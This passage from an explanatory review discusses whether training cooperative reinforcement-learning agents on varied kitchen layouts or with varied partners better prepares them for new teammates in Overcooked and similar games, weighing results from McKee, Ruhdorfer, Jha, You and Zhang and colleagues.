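The CEC agents in that comparison trained on more layouts and with fewer partners. To measure the effect of each difference, researchers have to vary layout and partner variety separately in training and then give every agent the same tests.

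### Crossing layouts with partners in training

The smallest such experiment has four training conditions. Here are invented scores for one agent from each, all tested with new partners in new kitchens:

| | One training partner | Many training partners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One training layout | 0 | 5 |
| Many training layouts | 80 | 120 |

Extra partners add 40 points when the agent trains on many layouts but only 5 when it trains on one. A researcher who tested each kind of variety only on its own would see a gain of 5 points from partners and 80 from layouts, and might conclude that partner variety is nearly worthless, even though the best agent needs both.

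The 5 also reflects a floor effect, because an agent that can't cook in the new kitchen can't show what it has learned about partners. In its training kitchen, the agent trained with many partners might score 130 with a new partner, while the agent trained with one might score only 60. Each of the four agents should therefore play in all four combinations of familiar and new partners and kitchens, which gives 16 average scores.

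If layout variety can replace partner variety, the two agents that trained on many layouts should score about the same with unfamiliar partners. If an agent needs both, the one that also trained with many partners should score clearly higher.

Training time must also be equal, either in total or for the tested agent alone. Suppose every agent trains for 3 billion steps. An agent with eight pre-trained partners then requires 27 billion steps, including its partners' training, while a self-play agent requires 3 billion. Giving the self-play agent 27 billion steps as well shows developers how best to use a fixed number of steps, while giving each tested agent 3 billion steps of its own shows which kind of experience improves an agent more. The answers may differ, so a study should ideally report both.

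### Four games, 10,000 levels and 16 partners

McKee and colleagues studied both kinds of variety in 2022, using small grid versions of four games:

- In HarvestPatch, six players collect apples, which stop growing back if the players strip a patch bare.
- In Traffic Navigation, eight players each try to reach their own destinations without colliding.
- In Overcooked, two players make tomato soup and see only a 7×7 window around themselves.
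- In Capture the Flag, two teams of two compete.

For the layout experiment, they trained agents with copies of themselves on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated levels, then tested them on 100 new ones. Each cell below gives the average reward on the training levels, then the reward on the new levels.

| Training levels | HarvestPatch | Traffic Navigation | Overcooked | Capture the Flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
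| 1 | 152.4 → 96.9 | 65.5 → 6.3 | 359.7 → 0.4 | 213.6 → 3.0 |
| 10 | 115.1 → 101.0 | 58.7 → 28.4 | 345.5 → 2.8 | 222.1 → 45.0 |
| 100 | 113.5 → 110.0 | 59.8 → 51.4 | 351.8 → 103.0 | 174.4 → 128.8 |
| 1,000 | 114.1 → 109.8 | 58.7 → 58.5 | 296.6 → 244.6 | 159.0 → 147.7 |
| 10,000 | 114.6 → 112.5 | 59.0 → 58.9 | 284.4 → 274.0 | 161.7 → 150.5 |

The number of training levels had a statistically significant effect on the gap between old and new levels in every game. The effect was strongest in Traffic Navigation (F(4,45) = 314.9) and Overcooked (F(4,45) = 106.8), and weaker in Capture the Flag (F(4,40) = 12.8) and HarvestPatch (F(4,45) = 4.8, p = 0.0025). F compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them, so a larger F means a clearer effect.

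The Overcooked column gives a score that the memorisation tests described earlier lacked, S(ego, ego; m′), which pairs a single-layout agent with its own copy in a new kitchen. This score is 0.4, down from 359.7, so changing the kitchen is enough to make these agents fail, even with a familiar partner. The agents trained on 10,000 levels lost only about 10 points. Their generator placed counters at random instead of reusing five wall plans, so an agent can cope with unfamiliar walls.

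McKee and colleagues' conclusion that a small amount of variety can help a lot holds for Traffic Navigation, but training on ten kitchens barely helped an Overcooked agent. Overcooked agents were also still losing 52 points at around 1,000 levels, where they describe the gap as approaching zero.

They then paired agents that had trained on different numbers of levels. On new Overcooked levels, an agent scored higher if either it or its partner had trained on more levels. On a level that both players had trained on, teams generally did worse when one player had trained only on that level and the other had trained on more. Two agents trained only on that level worked together fairly well, but the best teams came from agents with 100 or 1,000 training levels. The variety of training levels thus also affected which partners an agent could work with on a familiar level, which fits Jha and colleagues'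 later argument.

### What larger populations added

For the partner experiment, McKee and colleagues trained populations of 1, 2, 4 or 8 agents on a single level. In Capture the Flag, they also trained a population size of 16. The agents in a population learned at the same time by playing with one another and with copies of themselves.

Eight agents in a population could all act alike, so the researchers measured variety with a new statistic, expected action variation. They collected states from simulated games, estimated how likely each agent was to take each action in each state, and averaged the differences between agents. Suppose one agent moves up with probability 0.9 and presses "interact" with probability 0.1, while another does so with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. The difference is half the sum of the gaps, (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7. A value of 0 means all the agents behave identically,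 and 1 means they never choose the same action.

McKee and colleagues describe the statistic as the probability that two agents choose different actions. This is exact only for agents that don't randomise. If two agents each choose between two actions by tossing a fair coin, they will choose different actions half the time, but the difference between their policies is 0.

Variety rose with population size in every game. In Overcooked it went from 0.15 with two agents to 0.36 with four and 0.54 with eight. In Traffic Navigation it reached only 0.18. The researchers then tested the agents with members of other populations on the level they had trained on:

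| Population size | HarvestPatch reward | Traffic Navigation reward | Overcooked reward | Capture the Flag rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 191.6 | 56.8 | 199.5 | 751 |
| 2 | 190.5 | 55.7 | 263.6 | 936 |
| 4 | 186.7 | 57.5 | 281.1 | 1,042 |
| 8 | 184.2 | 58.8 | 302.9 | 1,123 |
| 16 | – | – | – | 1,145 |

(The last column uses Elo, the rating system from chess.)

Larger populations helped in Overcooked (F(3,76) = 5.2, p = 0.0077) and Capture the Flag, but made no detectable difference in HarvestPatch or Traffic Navigation. Lack of variety could explain the result in Traffic Navigation but not in HarvestPatch, where variety reached 0.49. Players in HarvestPatch may have had less to gain from adapting to one another.

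In Overcooked, populations of four and eight did significantly better than self-play. The 64-point gain from one agent to two looks large but was not significant (p = 0.10). Each agent trained for 3 billion steps regardless of population size, so a population of eight used eight times as much compute as a self-play agent. The experiment doesn't show whether using the extra compute in another way would have helped more.

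The study varied both factors, but not together. The layout experiment used single agents and the population experiment used single levels, so neither shows how agents trained with many partners on many levels perform. The agents in the population experiment also never played on new levels. McKee and colleagues did train four-agent populations on 1,000 HarvestPatch levels, but only to check their measure of variety. Giving the four agents different preferences about how to share rewards raised that measure from 0.30 to 0.37, but they did not report how well those populations played.

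Later studies filled some of these gaps. Jha and colleagues directly compared partner diversity with environment diversity and tested their agents with people. Other studies chose training layouts by algorithm instead of at random, or combined many layouts with many partners.

### Letting an algorithm choose the kitchens

Random generation produces many kitchens from which an agent learns little, because they are too easy or far too hard. A teacher algorithm tries to choose better ones, usually those with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible score in a kitchen and the agent's own. If a perfect pair could score 200 and the agent and its copy score 60, the regret is 140. In an impossible kitchen it is 0 − 0 = 0, so a teacher using the true regret would leave such kitchens out. Since nobody knows the best possible score, every method has to estimate it.

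In *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, Ruhdorfer and colleagues tried four ways of choosing layouts:

- Domain randomisation places everything at random and doesn't select.
- PLR (prioritised level replay) stores layouts with high estimated regret and returns to them in half of the training rounds.
- ACCEL edits stored layouts, for example by moving a pot or replacing a wall with floor.
- PAIRED trains a teacher network to build kitchens one object at a time. Two student agents try each kitchen, and the teacher earns more when their scores differ.

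The agents trained with copies of themselves for about 400 million steps, with five seeds per method. Ruhdorfer and colleagues also trained an "oracle" directly on the five standard layouts for half as many steps. They tested all the agents in self-play on the standard layouts, and all except the oracle on 32 further layouts, most rotated, mirrored or narrowed versions of a simple square kitchen.

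The test with new partners used 24 FCP agents for each standard layout. These came from eight training runs, each saved at three levels of skill, so some were deliberately weak. The last column averages the scores over the five layouts.

| Agent | Own copy, standard layouts | Own copy, 32 other layouts | FCP partners, standard layouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain randomisation | 4.2 | 13.1 | 22.2 |
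| PLR | 0.7 | 0.5 | 19.7 |
| ACCEL | 0.6 | 0.9 | 20.4 |
| PAIRED | 13.1 | 19.9 | 31.2 |
| Oracle | 216.8 | – | 70.3 |
| Random actions | – | – | 21.0 |
| Motionless | – | – | 5.5 |

Apart from the oracle, PAIRED scored highest, but its 13.1 points are worth less than one soup per game. The oracle's score of 216.8 shows that the layouts are playable and that the network can learn them.

PAIRED agents score higher with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves, but those partners had trained in the kitchens used for testing and the PAIRED agents hadn't. A random agent scores 21.0 with the same partners. Most of PAIRED's lead over it comes from Asymmetric Advantages, where PAIRED scores 45.7 and the random agent 7.4. In the other four kitchens, the average lead is only about 3 points.

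The oracle's score fell from 216.8 to 70.3 with the FCP partners, even though it had trained on all five layouts. That training clearly didn't make it good at working with these unfamiliar partners. Some of the drop must come from the partners being weak, but measuring how much would require a best response to each one. A second population, trained by MEP, gave similar results, with averages of 32.1 for PAIRED and 87.3 for the oracle.

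### Impossible kitchens and familiar walls

Jha and colleagues objected that nothing in this research stops the generator from producing unsolvable kitchens. A revised version of the paper confirms that the software doesn't check whether a layout is solvable. About a quarter of the randomly generated training layouts were unsolvable, and none of the four methods could guarantee solvable layouts even late in training.

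The objection applies only to training, because people designed the standard test layouts and the oracle could play them. Even in training, impossible kitchens probably explain only part of the failure. If a quarter of the 400 million steps taught the agents nothing, they still had 300 million useful ones, and the oracle mastered its five layouts in 200 million. That loss of 100 million steps would be much smaller than the gap between 400 million steps and CEC's 3 billion. Longer training might not have been enough either, since the PAIRED agents had stopped improving on their training layouts while still doing badly on the test layouts.

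The source of the test layouts may matter more. McKee and colleagues drew their training and test levels from the same generator. Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained agents on generated kitchens, which often became open and simple, and tested them on hand-made ones with narrow passages and long distances. The agents did worst in kitchens with those features.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues object in turn that CEC agents have already trained with the walls of the standard layouts. When they retrained CEC agents and tested them on the 32 other layouts, the agents averaged 0.46 points. Domain randomisation scored 13.1 on the same layouts, even though its training included unsolvable kitchens.

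If this result holds, CEC's success depends heavily on familiar walls. Ruhdorfer and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, and it lacks a control. They don't report how the retrained agents scored on the standard layouts, where the original CEC agents averaged 130.51 in cross-play. A similar score would show that the retraining worked and the new walls were the problem. A score near zero would point to a fault in the retraining or a mismatch in how the kitchen is encoded for the network.

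### Choosing the partner and kitchen together

All these teachers choose only the layout. MAESTRO, a method Samvelyan and colleagues published in 2023, chooses the layout and the other player as a pair. They developed it for competitive two-player games, where the other player is an opponent. Jha and colleagues cite it as evidence that partner and environment variety aren't fully independent, and that concentrating on either one can give worse results.

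A small invented example shows why separate choices can go wrong. The numbers are the agent's regret with each player in each layout:

| | Layout 1 | Layout 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Player B | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Average | 25 | 50 | |

A teacher that chose the player and layout separately by their average regret would pick Player B and Layout 2, which have a regret of 40 together. A teacher that compared player-layout pairs would pick Player A and Layout 2, which have a regret of 60.

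The finding may not apply to cooperative games. Jha and colleagues point out that in a competitive game, each player keeps looking for ways to beat the other, so self-play continues to produce new experiences, whereas in a cooperative game it settles into one routine. Ruhdorfer and colleagues left MAESTRO out of their comparison because its method of choosing opponents is hard to adapt to cooperation.

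*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha et al., 2025) adapted the idea by replacing regret with return, the score the pair earned. The agent trains with frozen earlier versions of itself. Each of these partners has a store of up to 1,000 layouts where the pair scored lowest. The teacher picks the partner whose store contains the lowest score, then usually picks one of that partner's low-scoring layouts.

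Choosing training kitchens by highest regret or by lowest return can give different results. Suppose the best pair could earn 200 in one kitchen, where the agent and its partner earn 120, and 40 in another, where they earn 20. The regret rule would choose the first kitchen, where the pair could gain 80 points, while the return rule would choose the second, where the pair scores lower. The return rule would also repeatedly choose an impossible kitchen, because its return is always zero. You et al. therefore required solvable layouts and checked that the cooks could reach every object. They acknowledge that their rule can still pick combinations of kitchen and partner that are too hard for the agent to learn from.

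They generated 6,000 kitchens of 7×5 cells for training and tested on five others, ranging from easy to hard. The main test used a single partner, a program that imitates human play with settings fitted to human data. With this partner, their method beat MAESTRO, PLR and domain randomisation on all five test layouts, averaged over three training seeds. PLR also improved when it selected layouts by return instead of regret. PLR trains by self-play, so partner diversity can't explain that gain, which makes it useful evidence about the selection rule.

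The experiment tested only one estimate of regret, so it doesn't count against regret in general. You et al. scored layouts for PLR and MAESTRO by "positive value loss", which is high when a game goes better than the agent predicted. The score is low when an agent expects to fail and does, even if a better agent could have earned much more. This may be why MAESTRO's store gradually filled with easy layouts. PAIRED estimates regret by comparing two students' actual scores. In Ruhdorfer et al.'s main comparison, it did better than random layouts, while PLR and ACCEL did worse.

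### What one human-like partner leaves open

You et al. played 100 games per layout with their human-like program, but playing more games with the same program can't show how the result would change with another partner. Comparing the methods with the same partner controls for that partner's general skill, but one method may still happen to suit its habits. For example, an agent that learns to wait for a slow partner might do well with a slow program but waste time with a quick person.

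The researchers partly addressed this with two other tests. In games with 20 people, their method earned the most on four of the five layouts but not on the hardest. In cross-play with agents from the other methods, it had the highest average, and both methods using regret did worse than random selection. Neither test included the separate comparison of PLR using return and PLR using regret, so the clearest evidence about the selection rule still depends on one partner.

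The study also doesn't show how much the partner population contributed. The closest comparison is between the full method and PLR with return, because both choose low-scoring layouts and only the full method has a population. But PLR stored up to 4,000 layouts in a single collection, whereas the full method kept up to 1,000 for each partner. You et al. also acknowledge that past versions of one agent don't supply very different strategies, so a small benefit from this population would be weak evidence about what more varied partners could add.

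### Adding noisy partners to CEC

In an extra experiment, Jha and colleagues combined partner and environment diversity by training CEC agents with the E3T method, setting the partner's randomness to 0.5.

| Agent | Five standard layouts | 100 new generated layouts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CEC | 130.51 | above 41.73 |
| CEC with E3T | 28.21 | 58.13 |
| CEC fine-tuned on one layout | above 130.51 | 41.73 |

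These are cross-play scores, so the partner was new in every case. On the standard layouts, adding E3T lowered CEC's score by more than 100 points. On the generated layouts, the combined agent beat the fine-tuned one by 16.4 points, but this is weak evidence about the effect of partner variety because fine-tuning in one kitchen had made the fine-tuned agent worse at playing in others. The right comparison is with plain CEC, which also beat the fine-tuned agent. The combined agent might have been better or worse than plain CEC on these layouts.

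Jha and colleagues blame the extra noise in training and suggest that a larger network and more time would help. The combined agent reached only about half of plain CEC's training reward in the same time. Part of this gap is unavoidable if the reward comes from games with the noisy partner, since even a perfect agent would score lower with a teammate that often acts at random. The scores on the standard layouts are better evidence that the combined agent learned less.

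Random actions are also a narrow form of partner variety. They put the agent in unusual states and teach it to cope with mistakes, but they don't expose it to competent partners who follow different conventions. The experiment suggests that this kind of noise is hard to combine with changing kitchens, but it doesn't show that partner variety in general is harmful or unnecessary.

### Can layouts replace partners?

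Jha and colleagues found that, for the same 3 billion steps, training on many layouts with one partner gave better cross-play than training on one layout with FCP's many partners. This result supports a narrower claim than their description of CEC as replacing partner diversity with environment diversity. They don't claim that partner variety adds nothing, and they plan to combine CEC with other methods.

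In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang and colleagues argue that agents need both partner and environment diversity in training. Their strongest evidence comes from the foraging game, where CEC agents lost points with new partners and CECP agents handled them better. CECP's prediction task and larger training budget may also have helped, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partner diversity.

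Differences between the games probably explain some of the disagreement. CEC agents came within about 2.5 percent of the perfect score with strangers in Dual Destination, where the players must stand on different goals. In Zhang and colleagues' foraging game, where the players must stand on the same goal, agents did clearly worse with strangers. The two games look similar enough to justify running the same CEC agents in both, changing only the rule about which goals earn points. McKee and colleagues' results also suggest that the game matters, since more partners helped in two of their games but not in the other two.

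**The network** can change which training method looks best. The network in the table above is a "mixture of experts", which divides the work among several small sub-networks. With it, PAIRED scored 13.1 on the standard layouts and domain randomisation scored 4.2. With a more conventional network, PAIRED scored 0.5 and domain randomisation scored 2.8. The choice of network could also change whether varying the layouts or varying the partners looks better. CECP's scores already depend partly on its added prediction task.

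Differences in training time can distort these comparisons. An agent facing both new partners and new kitchens has more to learn, so a short run may make the combination look worse than it is. This could explain the poor result of CEC with E3T, which trained for no longer than plain CEC. CECP used more compute, for a total of 21 billion steps including its partners' training. Researchers could test whether this explains its lead by giving a CEC agent the prediction task and 21 billion steps of self-play.

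The partner pool differs in every study. McKee et al. use partners that learned together, You et al. use past versions of an agent, E3T adds random actions, and CECP uses separately trained agents that can play in many kitchens. A failure with one pool doesn't rule out success with another. CECP's pool is the best suited to testing whether partner variety adds anything to layout variety, because its members can cook in the training kitchens and sometimes follow conflicting conventions.

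These differences could account for much of the disagreement, but no study has changed them one at a time. The most useful addition to CECP would be a cooperator that trains across the same kitchen layouts, with the same network, prediction task and number of steps, but with only one of the six partners. If it did as well with new partners as the full version does, training with the other five partners would have added no benefit beyond that of training across the layouts.
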